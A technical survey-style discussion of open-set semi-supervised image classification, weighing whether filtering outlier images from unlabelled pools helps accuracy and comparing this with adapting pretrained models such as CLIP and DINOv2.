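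The Covid-19 experiment is a more practical test. Over nine pools, *Dealing with Distribution Mismatch in Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Covid-19 Detection* reports correlations between distance and accuracy of −0.80 and −0.75 for AlexNet with 20 and 40 labels, and −0.67 and −0.66 for Densenet. The distance ranks the pools better than these correlations suggest, because accuracy levels off near 0.5 once a pool is bad enough, and a straight line fits that pattern badly. For Densenet with 40 labels, the rank correlation is −0.93. The closest pool, uncontaminated ChestX-ray8 at a distance of 1.04, gave the highest accuracy of the nine, and the Costa Rican images, at 30.9, gave the lowest.

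The ranking does not show whether even the closest pool is worth using. Using ChestX-ray8, the closest pool, gave 0.825, below the labels-only model's 0.851. The distance also has no natural cut-off at which a pool becomes useful.

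## When removing out-of-class data costs accuracy

OpenCoS and the X-ray filter both assume that a classifier learns better once unwanted images are removed. Fan, Kukleva and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *SSB* and found a case where it is false. SSB (Simple but Strong Baseline) is FixMatch with an added outlier detector. The test used CIFAR-10 with the six animal classes as known classes, 25 labels for each, and an unlabelled pool in which about 40% of the images were vehicles.

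The detector is the set of in-or-out classifiers from OpenMatch. Fan and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which pool images' pseudo-labels enter the loss: the detector with its usual threshold, the detector with a threshold tuned to let in more animal images, and FixMatch's plain confidence threshold of 0.95.

| Selection by | Share of the pool accepted (%) | Share of the animals accepted (%) | Accuracy on animals (%) |
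|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0.29 | 0.47 | 47.20 |
| Detector, tuned | 58.09 | 93.86 | 86.53 |
| Confidence | 94.22 | 92.14 | 91.65 |

At its usual threshold the detector accepted about 145 images, fewer than the 150 that already had labels. The confidence threshold produced the best classifier, although it accepted nearly all the images and only 58.30% of those were animals. Judging from the figures, it accepted about 98% of the vehicles, a larger share than of the animals.

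Even a perfect detector would have lowered accuracy. When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to remove the pseudo-labelled vehicles, accuracy fell from 91.65% to 88.28%. They tested this on a single split of the data, but SSB's accuracy varied by only about a quarter of a point between random seeds, so a drop of 3.4 points is unlikely to be chance. Plain FixMatch averaged 91.94% over three seeds and SSB 91.74%, so the high accuracy did not come from SSB's extra parts.

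### Why a truck labelled "horse" might help

Fan and colleagues suggest that outliers act as extra variations of the known classes. In a CIFAR-100 experiment, the outliers that the network most confidently classified as "sea" were pictures of other things with sea in the background. A network trained on only 25 labelled pictures of the sea could learn something from these.

This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 result less well, because trucks and ships don't look much like horses and frogs. Fan and colleagues did not test whether outliers that resemble a class help more than other outliers.

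An experiment by Han, Ye and Zhan (2022), in *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning*, also counts against removing out-of-class data. They tested which labels would be best for outliers if the outliers were known exactly. The unlabelled pools contained only outliers, and each known class had 100 labels, or 400 on CIFAR-10. One option gave each outlier class the label of a different known class, so that all ships were labelled as birds, for example. Han and colleagues tried ten random assignments and kept the best.

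| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers left out | 76.21 | 88.33 | 58.68 | 39.08 | 48.12 |
| Labels of known classes | 75.99 | 84.40 | 50.52 | 34.90 | 45.60 |
| One extra class for all outliers | 77.95 | 88.31 | 58.76 | 40.06 | 49.56 |
| Their true classes | 79.25 | 92.07 | 63.90 | 45.28 | 55.96 |

Giving out-of-class examples known-class labels lowered accuracy on all five datasets, even with the best of ten assignments. However, these assignments ignored which known class the examples resembled, whereas pseudo-labelling assigns each example to the class the network rates as most similar. The experiment therefore shows that arbitrary known-class labels lower accuracy, but not whether well-matched ones help.

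The true classes improved accuracy in every case, by 3 to 8 points. Han and colleagues suggest that learning to tell aeroplanes from trucks teaches a network about wings, which then helps it tell birds from dogs.

Another possible explanation is that the FixMatch loss trains the network on a wrong class for the truck but also trains it to give the same answer for two altered copies of a picture, which is useful whatever the picture shows. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Exploration and Exploitation of Unlabeled Data for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* and also tried a pool with no in-class images.

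When the labelled data covered ten CIFAR-100 classes and the unlabelled pool came from the other 90, FixMatch reached 68.7% accuracy, compared with 47.3% for training on the labels alone. When the labelled data were house numbers and the pool was CIFAR-100 photographs, it reached 43.4%, compared with 24.6%. Photographs of seas and wolves don't resemble digits, so resemblance cannot explain the second gain.

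The labels-only models may have been weak, though, since 24.6% is a low score for ten digits with 25 labels each. He et al. found the reverse on CIFAR-10, where FixMatch with no in-class images in the unlabelled pool scored about 20 points below the labels-only baseline. Training on outliers can evidently teach useful features, but it doesn't always.

### Harm from mislabelled in-class images

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, argue that filters target the wrong images. They compared the gradients from unlabelled images with the direction in which correct supervision would move the network. Gradients from outliers were mostly at right angles to that direction, so they added noise without undoing what the network had learned from the labels. Gradients from difficult in-class images with wrong pseudo-labels often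 pointed against it.

Suppose the labelled images give the gradient $g_s = (1, 0)$. An out-of-class truck image with the gradient (0, 2) does not change the first coordinate of the update, but a deer mislabelled as a horse, with the gradient (−1, 1), cancels the labelled step. A filter that rejects unusual-looking images removes the truck, but it also removes the difficult deer images whose pseudo-labels were right.

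Chen and colleagues correct the gradient instead of selecting images. When the pool's gradient $g_u$ has a negative dot product with $g_s$, they subtract the opposing part:

$$\tilde g_u = g_u - \frac{g_u \cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\, g_s$$

This turns (−1, 1) into (0, 1). The correction raised IOMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with five labels per class from 89.87% to 91.87%. It raised the accuracy of OpenMatch, which suffers from over-rejection, only from 47.26% to 47.38%. The gain was below one percentage point in 22 of the 27 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Opposing gradients therefore seem to explain only a small part of the accuracy that these methods lose.

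### The cost to outlier detection

Accepting outliers is a disadvantage if the finished model also has to detect them. Fan and colleagues averaged two AUROC figures, one for the vehicles, which were in the pool, and one for outliers from other datasets, which were not.

| Small network in front of the classifier and detector | Selection by confidence | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
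| None | no | 78.05 | 89.67 |
| None | yes | 90.28 | 63.46 |
| One, shared by both | yes | 90.93 | 63.87 |
| One for each | yes | 91.65 | 94.76 |

In the first two rows, the classifier and the detector both work directly on the encoder's features. In this setup, selecting by confidence raised accuracy by 12 points but cut AUROC by 26. Nearly all of the drop in AUROC came from the vehicles, which had an AUROC of 44.11%, worse than chance, while outliers from other datasets still had 82.81%. The classifier had trained on the trucks as animals, so the encoder had moved their features among those of the animals, and the detector could no longer separate them.

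The remedy is a projection head, a small two-layer network on top of the encoder like the one in SimCLR. Suppose the encoder describes a horse as (1, 0) and a truck as (1, 3), where the second number records wheels. The classifier's head can drop the second number and treat the truck as a horse without any change to the encoder, while the detector's head can keep that number and flag the truck. If both tasks share a head, they have to use the same output, and the conflict returns, as the third row shows.

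To check that the two heads learn different things, Fan and colleagues retrained the detector's last layer on the output of the classifier's head, and its AUROC on vehicles fell from 89.18% to 53.99%. A head with a single layer worked nearly as well as one with two. *Trash to Treasure* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2021) had already described a related conflict, in which a detector that sorts images only into known and unknown pulls all the known classes together while the classifier pushes them apart.

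Separate heads add only 1.4 points of accuracy, so someone who needs only the classifier can leave out both the heads and the detector. The detector may even lower accuracy. When Kong and colleagues tested SSB with between five and 65 labels per class, it scored below plain FixMatch in ten of eleven settings. On ImageNet-30 with 1% of the labels, SSB reached 54.9% and FixMatch 72.7%. SSB trains its classifier on the same kind of pseudo-labels as FixMatch, so its lower accuracy probably comes from the added heads or the detector's own training.

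### A case where perfect removal helped

Zhao, Li and colleagues also removed outliers using perfect knowledge of which examples were outliers, and accuracy went up. They used DomainNet-Real, a set of photographs in 345 classes, with 20 known classes, 25 labelled examples per known class and 50,000 outliers in the unlabelled pool. A model trained only on the labelled examples scored 41.6%.

| Treatment of the outliers | Accuracy (%) |
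|---|---|
| Ordinary FixMatch loss | 49.7 |
| Loss set to zero | 54.3 |
| SimCLR loss, which needs no labels | 56.7 |
| Absent from the pool | 60.7 |

Setting the loss to zero is close to what Fan and colleagues did, but it gained 4.6 points here, whereas they lost 3.4. Removing the outliers from the pool gained another 6.4 points. Zhao, Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of in-class images in each batch. Batch normalisation could also explain it, since images with zero loss stay in the batch. The SimCLR row shows that the outliers were still somewhat useful here, as long as they got no class labels.

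On CIFAR-100, the same group's full method scored higher than FixMatch on the clean pool with 10, 20 or 30 known classes, but not with 40. The method divides the pool images of each pseudo-label into ten clusters, treats the two clusters nearest the labelled images as in-class, and draws batches in turn from the raw pool and from progressively purer selections. With 10 known classes it scored 85.5% and FixMatch 84.8%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. With 20, the scores were 76.0% and 72.3%.

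These results favour using outliers, but they are not evidence against filtering, because the method filters too. Plain FixMatch never did better on the contaminated pool than on the clean one. On the contaminated pool, it scored 80.8% with ten known classes and 72.2% with 20. A likely reason for the wins is that the clean pool is small. Ten classes of CIFAR-100 supply only 4,750 unlabelled images, and the outliers add 45,000 more for the encoder to learn from.

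### Keeping outliers in training without calling them animals

If the encoder learns something from outliers and the harm comes from their pseudo-labels, the obvious compromise is to train on outliers without pseudo-labels. Huang and colleagues first trained the network on all the images, including outliers, to predict how far each had been rotated, a task that needs no class labels. They then filtered the outliers out of the pseudo-label training. In Fan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 labels per class, this method reached 83.21% accuracy, well below plain FixMatch.

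Han and colleagues found that pseudo-labels for outliers are concentrated in a few classes. When the unlabelled pool contained only vehicles, the trained network assigned about 99% of the vehicles in the test set to a single animal class, along with 14% of the pictures of the other five animals. Their method therefore accepts the same number of pseudo-labels for every class, keeping the most confident ones. It clusters the low-confidence images and trains on the clusters as additional classes.

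Choi, Park and colleagues, in *Let the Void Be Void* (AAAI 2026), object to forcing outliers into any class or cluster. Their method, SkipAlign, pulls a pool image towards the prototype of its predicted class only if both the classifier and the outlier detector are confident that it belongs there. The rest get no pull, only a gentle push away from all the prototypes. For an image with projected features $z$ and predicted class $\hat k$ the loss is

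$$\ell(z) = -\Phi\,\frac{\text{sim}(z,\mu_{\hat k})}{T} + \log\sum_{j}\exp\!\left(\frac{\text{sim}(z,\mu_j)}{T}\right)$$

where $\mu_j$ is the prototype of class $j$, sim is the cosine similarity, and $\Phi$ is 1 if the image passes both tests and 0 otherwise. Suppose a truck fails them, $T$ is 0.5, and its similarity is 0.7 to the horse prototype and 0.1 to the other five. About 40% of the push is then away from "horse" and 12% away from each of the others. The trucks can end up anywhere that is far from the animals.

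Choi and colleagues compared SkipAlign with SSB, IOMatch and ProSub. ProSub scores images by their angle to the subspace that the known classes span. Each cell gives accuracy, then AUROC averaged over outliers from the pool and from other datasets.

| Accuracy / AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10, 6 known classes | CIFAR-100, 55 known | CIFAR-100, 80 known | ImageNet-30, 20 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOMatch | 93.2 / 83.7 | 69.5 / 73.6 | 64.5 / 70.0 | 84.5 / 71.4 |
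| SSB | 84.5 / 75.5 | 69.4 / 80.8 | 64.3 / 75.7 | 91.8 / 82.0 |
| ProSub | 88.0 / 87.8 | 63.6 / 76.5 | 55.2 / 74.6 | 92.7 / 88.5 |
| SkipAlign | 92.0 / 94.9 | 71.6 / 82.8 | 67.2 / 80.1 | 92.8 / 90.7 |

The CIFAR columns have 25 labels per class and the ImageNet-30 column has 65. SkipAlign had the best AUROC in every column and the best accuracy in all but the first. Choi and colleagues did not include plain FixMatch, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy special treatment of outliers adds.

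In SkipAlign's ablation on CIFAR-100 with 80 known classes, accuracy was 64.7% without any of the new losses. It rose to 67.2% with the losses that tighten the labelled classes alone, with the pool loss alone, and with both. AUROC rose from 78.0% to 79.7%, 80.0% and 80.9% respectively. This suggests that once the labelled classes are tight, the pool loss mainly improves detection and adds little accuracy. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that SkipAlign still struggles when new classes resemble the known ones, as with scene photographs when the known classes come from CIFAR-100.

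*Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers*, by Yuan and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and gives all suspected outliers one shared location, the hub. The hub is the average of the class prototypes, and training spreads the prototypes evenly around it like the ends of spokes. With six classes, the cosine between any two spokes is −0.2 in the most even arrangement.

A second output produces a non-negative amount of evidence $e_c$ for each of the $C$ classes, and the uncertainty of an image is

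$$u = \frac{C}{\sum_{c}(e_c + 1)}$$

With six classes, the uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when the total evidence is 54. In every batch, the method removes the pseudo-labels from the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty and adds a loss that pulls their features towards the hub.

Yuan and colleagues prove that evidence stays low near the hub if the evidence function is smooth and the selected images gather there. The theorem does not show that outliers end up near the hub. For example, a truck that the network classifies as a horse with high confidence is not among the most uncertain 10% of images, so the method does not pull it toward the hub. The 10% is also fixed, so on a pool with no outliers the method would remove the pseudo-labels from one in-class image in ten.

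The unlabelled pools combined outliers with very uneven numbers of images per known class. With ten labels per class, the method scored 71.55% on CIFAR-10, against 64.45% for FreeMatch and 67.33% for IOMatch. On CIFAR-100 it scored 42.65%, 3.25 points above FixMatch, the best of the other methods there. On the fine-grained Food-101 it beat FreeMatch by about 0.2 points. Across the five datasets and two label counts, it beat FixMatch, FreeMatch and SoftMatch, which all ignore outliers, by a statistically significant margin in 8 of 30 comparisons and tied in the other 22.

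Most of the gain came from the treatment of the known classes. With four labels per class on CIFAR-10, the complete method added 18.7 points over its baseline, and the outlier module contributed 2.6 of them. Averaged over three label counts, that module added 2.06 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.45 on CIFAR-100. The outliers in both pools were ImageNet pictures, so the module may partly have detected which dataset an image came from.

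Studies differ on whether outliers should be grouped together. Yuan and colleagues found that using one hub for all suspected outliers beat separating them into clusters by 0.5 to 4.8 points, even when the clustering was given the true number of unknown classes. Han and colleagues found that separating outliers by their true classes beat putting them all in a single extra class. Both findings can hold if clustering is too inaccurate in practice to give the benefit of true labels.

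### Why the experiments disagree

The number of labels is the best-tested explanation. Fan and colleagues compared OpenMatch, which uses its detector to filter the unlabelled data, with plain FixMatch at two label counts.

| Accuracy (%) | FixMatch, 25 labels per class | OpenMatch, 25 | FixMatch, 50 | OpenMatch, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 known classes | 91.94 | 54.88 | 91.33 | 91.31 |
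| CIFAR-100, 55 known | 69.89 | 67.09 | 73.28 | 71.90 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 known | 63.58 | 52.13 | 67.06 | 66.90 |

Doubling the labels closed nearly the whole gap in two of the three settings. This fits Kong and colleagues' account of over-rejection, but it does not explain why perfect removal reduced accuracy. A filter can also work with few labels, as OpenCoS did with four per class.

OpenCoS may cope with out-of-class data because it uses a fixed distance in a representation learned without labels. This is conjecture, because none of these groups compared a fixed distance with a learned detector on the same network and data. In Fan and colleagues' set-up, a fixed distance could not have helped just by removing vehicles, since even perfect removal gave lower accuracy than no filtering. OpenCoS also keeps training on the images it rejects, which fits the finding that discarding them is wasteful.

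The share of outliers cannot explain the sharpest conflict, because filtering improved results for Park and colleagues and worsened them for Fan and colleagues on the same animals and vehicles, at the same contamination rate of 40%. Over a wider range, the evidence is confounded. Zhao, Li and colleagues varied the share by changing the number of known classes, which also changes the difficulty of the task. Fan and colleagues raised the share from 30% to 60% in a pool of fixed size, and SSB fell from 92.5% to 90.6%, but they did not repeat the perfect-removal experiment at either level.

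It is also untested whether near outliers are worth keeping and far ones worth removing. Far outliers can help, since CIFAR-100 photographs improved accuracy on house numbers. An experiment that removed near and far outliers in turn, with everything else fixed, would test this.

How well the method performs without filtering probably matters more than any of these. In Park and colleagues' experiment, FixMatch collapsed during training, so a filter had plenty of room to improve accuracy. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, FixMatch reached 92% without a filter, which left very little room. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it does not account for DomainNet-Real, where FixMatch scored far below what it achieved with a clean pool. The images there were larger and the batches much smaller, which may have made outliers more disruptive.

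Differences between implementations are large enough to produce some of the disagreement. On ImageNet-30 with 5% of the labels, OpenMatch scored 78.75% in Fan and colleagues' tests, 63.5% in Kong and colleagues' and 86.72% in Chen and colleagues', although all three used the same type of network and 20 known classes. It scored two points below FixMatch in Chen and colleagues' tests and 24 points below it in Kong and colleagues'.

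## Adapting a large pretrained model instead

A project with few labels can take an existing model pretrained on web images and adapt it using only those labels. Because the project doesn't use its unlabelled pool, outliers there do no harm and don't need to be filtered out.

### Classifying with class names

CLIP can classify pictures without any labelled examples. Its text encoder turns a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a deer", into a feature vector, and CLIP predicts the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. Prompt tuning replaces the words around the class name with a few vectors and adjusts those vectors on the labelled pictures, while both of CLIP's encoders stay frozen.

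The probability of class $i$ for a picture $x$ is

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x),\, g([P, c_i]))/T\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(f(x),\, g([P, c_j]))/T\big)}$$

where $f$ is the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder, $c_i$ the name of class $i$, $P$ the learned vectors and $T$ the temperature. Suppose $T$ is 0.01 and a picture has similarity 0.27 to the deer caption, 0.25 to the horse caption and 0.20 to those of the other four animals. The classifier gives "deer" about 88% and "horse" about 12%.

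In *Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues compared this approach with semi-supervised methods on pools that contain outliers. They adapted CLIP with 100 labels per class on CIFAR-10 and 50 per class on two subsets of ImageNet, without using the pool. CoOp is the original form of prompt tuning, and PromptSRC also adds learned vectors inside the image encoder. DWD-SL is a semi-supervised method that makes extra training images with a diffusion model.

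| Accuracy on known classes (%) | CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the pool | ImageNet-30 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 78.91 | 70.07 | 65.11 |
| IOMatch | 77.66 | 79.23 | 66.85 |
| DWD-SL | 80.05 | 82.20 | 82.81 |
| CLIP, no training | 79.30 | 98.80 | 87.70 |
| CLIP with CoOp | 87.87 | 99.33 | 91.37 |
| CLIP with PromptSRC | 92.27 | 99.30 | 91.70 |

CLIP used no labels and still beat every semi-supervised method on both ImageNet subsets. PromptSRC beat FixMatch by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet-100. Prompt tuning takes minutes, while semi-supervised training on CIFAR takes hours.

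The comparison probably exaggerates these gaps. Lv and colleagues copied the semi-supervised results from the paper that introduced DWD-SL, so the two sets of results almost certainly come from different networks and starting weights, as well as different uses of the pool. SkipAlign, a stronger competitor, reached 92.8% on ImageNet-30 in its own paper's tests, with 20 known classes and 65 labels for each, which would shrink CLIP's lead there from 17 points to between six and seven. If the CIFAR-10 pool contained only CIFAR-100 images, as described, every image in it was an outlier and even a perfect filter would have kept none of them.

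When the unlabelled pool is clean, the result on CIFAR-10 reverses. With 25 labels per class, FixMatch scored 94.93% and PromptSRC 90.10%, and FixMatch also led with four and with 400. So on these small images, clean unlabelled data helped more than CLIP's pretraining.

### Limits of the CLIP results

CLIP is weak on CIFAR because the pictures are small. The model takes pictures 224 pixels wide, and enlarging a 32-pixel picture sevenfold to fit blurs it. Lv and colleagues measured the effect by shrinking the pictures of STL-10, a ten-class collection of 96-pixel photographs. CLIP with no further training scored 97.40% at full size, 95.00% at 64 pixels, 83.40% at 32 and 49.30% at 16. Prompt tuning with PromptSRC recovered much of the loss, scoring 92.30% at 32 pixels and 76.97% at 16.

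Lv and colleagues also report that CLIP struggles with broad classes, such as a "device" class that covers both the abacus and the acoustic guitar. Their evidence comes from a version of ImageNet with 127 such classes. However, the CLIP figures they give for it are identical to their CIFAR-100 figures, including the error margins (46.00% without training, then 60.33 ± 0.17 and 64.37 ± 0.34 for PromptSRC). This looks like a copying error, so the claim still needs evidence.

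CLIP also uses the class names, which the other methods don't. A semi-supervised network has to learn what "deer" means from the labelled pictures. CLIP's pretraining data may well include the test classes, or even the test pictures, so its scores on everyday objects are weak evidence of how well it would do on rare ones.

These tests also don't measure whether the model notices a new class. Suppose a truck image has a similarity of 0.18 to the horse caption and 0.16 to each of the other five animal captions. CLIP would label it a horse with 60% probability. If "truck" were on the list of names and the image had a similarity of 0.28 to its caption, CLIP would assign nearly all the probability to "truck", but adding the name requires already expecting trucks in the data.

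Lv and colleagues ran a test in which half the classes had no labels. On ImageNet-100, PromptSRC, which adapts CLIP, reached 89.5% on the new classes, against 79.6% for OwMatch+, a semi-supervised method that trained on unlabelled images of them. But CLIP was given the names of the new classes at test time, so the task was ordinary classification with more classes.

### The same pretrained weights with and without a pool

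Zhang and colleagues ran a fairer test by giving both sides the same pretrained model. They avoided the usual benchmarks because a linear classifier on frozen features already does well there, reaching 85.0% on CIFAR-10 with CLIP and 91.7% with DINOv2. Their six datasets are harder: textures, scenes, satellite photographs, grades of diabetic eye disease, counts of objects in synthetic images, and distances in driving scenes. On the eye images, with 80 labels per class, the linear classifier reached only 35.9% with CLIP and 41.2% with DINOv2.

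Zhang and colleagues tested each dataset with two label counts, which makes 12 settings. The counts ranged from one label per class for the satellite photographs to 80 for the eye images. They adapted each model with LoRA, which trains small matrices that are added to the frozen weights, or with AdaptFormer, which inserts small trainable layers. FineSSL is a recent semi-supervised method built for pretrained models. The table gives the average over the 12 settings, and its last two rows are explained below.

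| Average accuracy (%) | CLIP, LoRA | CLIP, AdaptFormer | DINOv2, LoRA | DINOv2, AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.7 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 51.6 |
| FixMatch | 53.7 | 53.7 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| FlexMatch | 56.2 | 53.9 | 48.6 | 47.8 |
| SoftMatch | 59.7 | 56.3 | 50.2 | 48.5 |
| FineSSL | 53.9 | 51.6 | 49.8 | 46.8 |
| Self-training, one model's labels | 54.7 | 56.7 | 52.9 | 52.5 |
| Self-training, four models' votes | 60.5 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 61.5 |

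The four standard methods fell below the labels-only baseline in 13 of the 16 combinations, and in 110 of the 192 individual settings behind these averages. The unlabelled pools contained no outliers, so even a perfect filter could not have improved these results.

Zhang and colleagues chose settings without labels, by ranking each candidate on seven measures of how well its features and predictions form groups. Their search favoured the baseline, because it covered the learning rate, the strength of the image alterations, the size of the added parts and a form of regularisation for the baseline, but only the learning rate for the semi-supervised methods. Oliver and colleagues had warned about the opposite bias, an under-tuned baseline. Some of the 13 defeats might disappear with equal tuning, though probably not the ones of six to nine points with DINOv2.

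The results also depend strongly on the task, which the averages hide. On satellite photographs with two labels per class, all 16 combinations beat the baseline, and SoftMatch raised CLIP with LoRA from 72.1% to 83.7%. On driving distances with five labels per class, all 16 did worse than the baseline. This is probably because satellite scenes such as airports and forests are visibly distinct, whereas distance ranges blend into one another, leaving no clear gap between classes for pseudo-labelling to rely on.

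Starting SoftMatch from a better model still gave lower accuracy than training on the labels alone. Zhang and colleagues adapted DINOv2 on the labels and then continued with SoftMatch. On driving distances, the labels-only model scored 54.0%, SoftMatch alone 27.9% and the two in sequence 50.1%. On textures, the corresponding scores were 68.4%, 64.0% and 63.5%.

### Votes from several models

Zhang and colleagues' own method uses the pool without a threshold. They adapt CLIP and DINOv2 on only the labelled images, each once with LoRA and once with AdaptFormer, which gives four models. Each model then assigns a class to every image in the pool. If three models predict "meadow" and one predicts "golf course", the image's label becomes 75% meadow and 25% golf course. Finally, they train a fresh copy of one pretrained model on these mixed labels.

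They count votes instead of averaging probabilities because the models differ in how confident they are, and an overconfident model would dominate an average.

Training on the voted labels beat labels-only training by 4.8 to 9.8 points on average. Labels from a single model beat the baseline in two of the four columns and lost in the other two, so the gain depends on having several different models. The tables don't include the accuracy of the four models voting directly on the test images, which would need no pool, so it isn't clear how much the pool contributed. A single final model still takes less compute to run than four.

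This method trains on every image, so it would have no protection against outliers in the pool. Disagreement between the models' votes might identify the outliers, as disagreement between the ten heads did for Kong and colleagues, but the four models share two encoders and could easily give a truck the same animal label. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on a pool containing outliers.

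### Letting the pretrained model sort the pool

A method can freeze the network and still select from the unlabelled pool. *Prompt-Driven Efficient Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early example, OpenPrompt, which uses a learned border of pixels. OpenPrompt first trains a network and the border on the labelled images, then freezes the network and adjusts only the border on the pool.

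OpenPrompt finds outliers by distance. It keeps one centre for the in-class features and one for the suspected outliers, and accepts an image if

$$\frac{d_{\text{in}}}{d_{\text{out}}} \le 0.5$$

where the two distances run from the image's features to the two centres. An image at distances 2 and 5 passes, while one at distances 3 and 5 does not, although it lies closer to the in-class centre. The rejected images train a second border, and a loss term pushes the two borders apart.

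OpenPrompt adjusted 0.16 million parameters, against 23.44 million for OpenMatch, and separated outliers about equally well. With 100 labels per class, both had an AUROC of 99.7% on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 with 55 known classes OpenPrompt had 87.0% against OpenMatch's 86.5%. The paper reports no accuracy on the known classes, so it does not show whether the selection improved the classifier. The settings were also tuned to maximise AUROC on a validation set, which requires known outliers. OpenPrompt's design anticipated the later methods, but its features were weaker because the frozen network had learned only from the labelled images.

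Newer methods use CLIP's captions to select images. In *Semi-Supervised Adaptation of Vision-Language Models for Image Classification*, Mekhalfi, Al Rahhal and colleagues (2026) did this for satellite photographs with five labels per class. After a short warm-up on the labels, each round of training permanently moves the $k$ pool images most similar to each class's caption into the labelled set. On NWPU, which has 45 scene types, accuracy rose from 76.34% after the warm-up to 95.07%. On the smaller UC Merced set, it rose from 87.81% to 99.09%.

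The warm-up lasted 10 of the 200 iterations, so a model trained longer on labels alone might have closed part of the gap. Taking the same number of images from each class was essential. When Mekhalfi and colleagues took the most similar images regardless of class, NWPU accuracy fell from 94.92% to 42.33%, because the easy classes crowded out the others.

This pool was clean and almost perfectly balanced, and the method relies on both properties. About 25,000 NWPU training images are unlabelled. Each round labels five images per class, 225 in total, so the pool runs out after 111 rounds, well before the end of training. Every image therefore ends up with a label, which in a contaminated pool would include every outlier.

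Other recent methods share this gap. *Visual Distribution Anchoring for Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2026) uses frozen classifiers to divide an unlabelled pool among the classes, then builds each class's prototype from the images assigned to it, all without training. An outlier assigned to a class can therefore shift that class's prototype. A cap on the number of images per class limits the shift if the outliers rank low.

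With pretrained models too, discarding doubtful images can waste information. *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (2026) finds that these models' pseudo-labels do not divide neatly into clean and noisy ones, and that discarding those with low confidence can lose information about uncertain parts of the data.

A model that takes any list of class names as text can also label outliers instead of rejecting them. *Leveraging Out-of-Distribution Unlabeled Images* (2025) uses such a model for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The model labels the out-of-distribution images, and a segmentation network then trains on them. With 92 labelled images, the method beat two earlier ones by 3.5 and 3.0 points of mean overlap between predicted and true regions. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that outliers help most when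 they are labelled with their true classes.

### When the list of names is incomplete

A model can name the outliers only if its list of class names includes them. *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (Qin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the list is incomplete. In wildlife monitoring, for example, the cameras also photograph species that nobody put on the list. CLIP adapts on unlabelled pictures of all the classes with only some of the names, and the test then uses every name.

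Ordinary adaptation often makes a pretrained model worse when the unlabelled data includes classes missing from the list of names. CLIP must give every image a listed name, so it labels a picture of an unlisted species with the nearest one, and training on that label pulls the learned vectors towards the listed classes. With 30% of the names missing, seven of nine earlier methods averaged below CLIP without adaptation over eight datasets. CLIP scored 54.79%, and the nine methods ranged from 49.64% to 55.15%.

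The remedy of Qin and colleagues is to invent stand-ins for the missing names:

1. They select the pictures that CLIP assigns most confidently to each listed class. On these they train a small linear layer that turns a picture's features into made-up words, so that the text encoder maps those words close to the class's real caption.
2. They apply the layer to the whole pool and cluster the results into twice as many groups as there are listed names. With 70 names, that gives 140 groups.
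3. They drop groups with very few pictures, and represent each remaining group by the made-up words of the picture closest to its centre.
4. They tune the prompt on the real names and the made-up ones together.

The average rose to 57.72%, 2.9 points above untrained CLIP. On six of the datasets with 40% of the names missing, tuning on the listed names alone raised the average from 55.16% to 55.49%, and adding the made-up names raised it to 57.54%. The number of groups is a guess, since nobody knows how many classes are missing, but the groups don't have to match the classes exactly.

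Nearly half of the overall gain came from one dataset of 45 types of satellite scene, which Zhang and colleagues and Mekhalfi and colleagues also used. Accuracy on it rose from 54.48% to 65.26%, while accuracy on the other seven datasets rose by an average of 1.8 percentage points.

Using a newer model helped much more than adaptation did. On five of the datasets, CLIP without adaptation averaged 48.6%, and PE-Core, an image-text model from 2025, averaged 71.1%, also without adaptation. Adapting PE-Core by Qin and colleagues' method added 2.9 points. Park and colleagues saw a similar pattern with different encoders.

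### What is left for the filter

How much a filter can add depends first on how accurate the adapted model already is. On ImageNet-30, PromptSRC reaches 99.30%, so using the unlabelled pool could add less than a point, and filtering it isn't worth the effort. On the satellite scenes, where CLIP starts near 54%, the pool helped in all three studies, so keeping it clean is worth some effort. But low accuracy doesn't guarantee that the pool will help. On the eye images, models trained only on labelled data scored between 39% and 53% with 80 labels per class, and the standard semi-supervised methods mostly did worse.

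Even when the pool helps, methods that select images by caption still need a stopping rule. Suppose a pool contains 30,000 animals and 20,000 vehicles, and CLIP ranks every animal above every vehicle. If each round adds five images for each of six animal classes, the animals run out after 1,000 rounds and every later round adds only vehicles. Choosing when to stop is the same problem as choosing a threshold, and the contamination rate is still unknown.

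*Beyond Retraining* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold without any training. It corrects the skew in an image-text model's scores, fits a mixture of two Gaussians to them and places the threshold between the two. The mixture estimates the size of each group, so it should cope better than Otsu's method when outliers are few. It still assumes two groups, which is false when the unlabelled data contains no outliers.

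CLIP is still poor at detecting near outliers because it is weak on fine distinctions. *CLIP-driven Coarse-to-fine Semantic Guidance* (Li, Huang and Guan, 2025) therefore filters the pool in stages, from coarse to fine. A distance score on DINOv2 features may work better on pools with near outliers, since it does better than CLIP on related classes.

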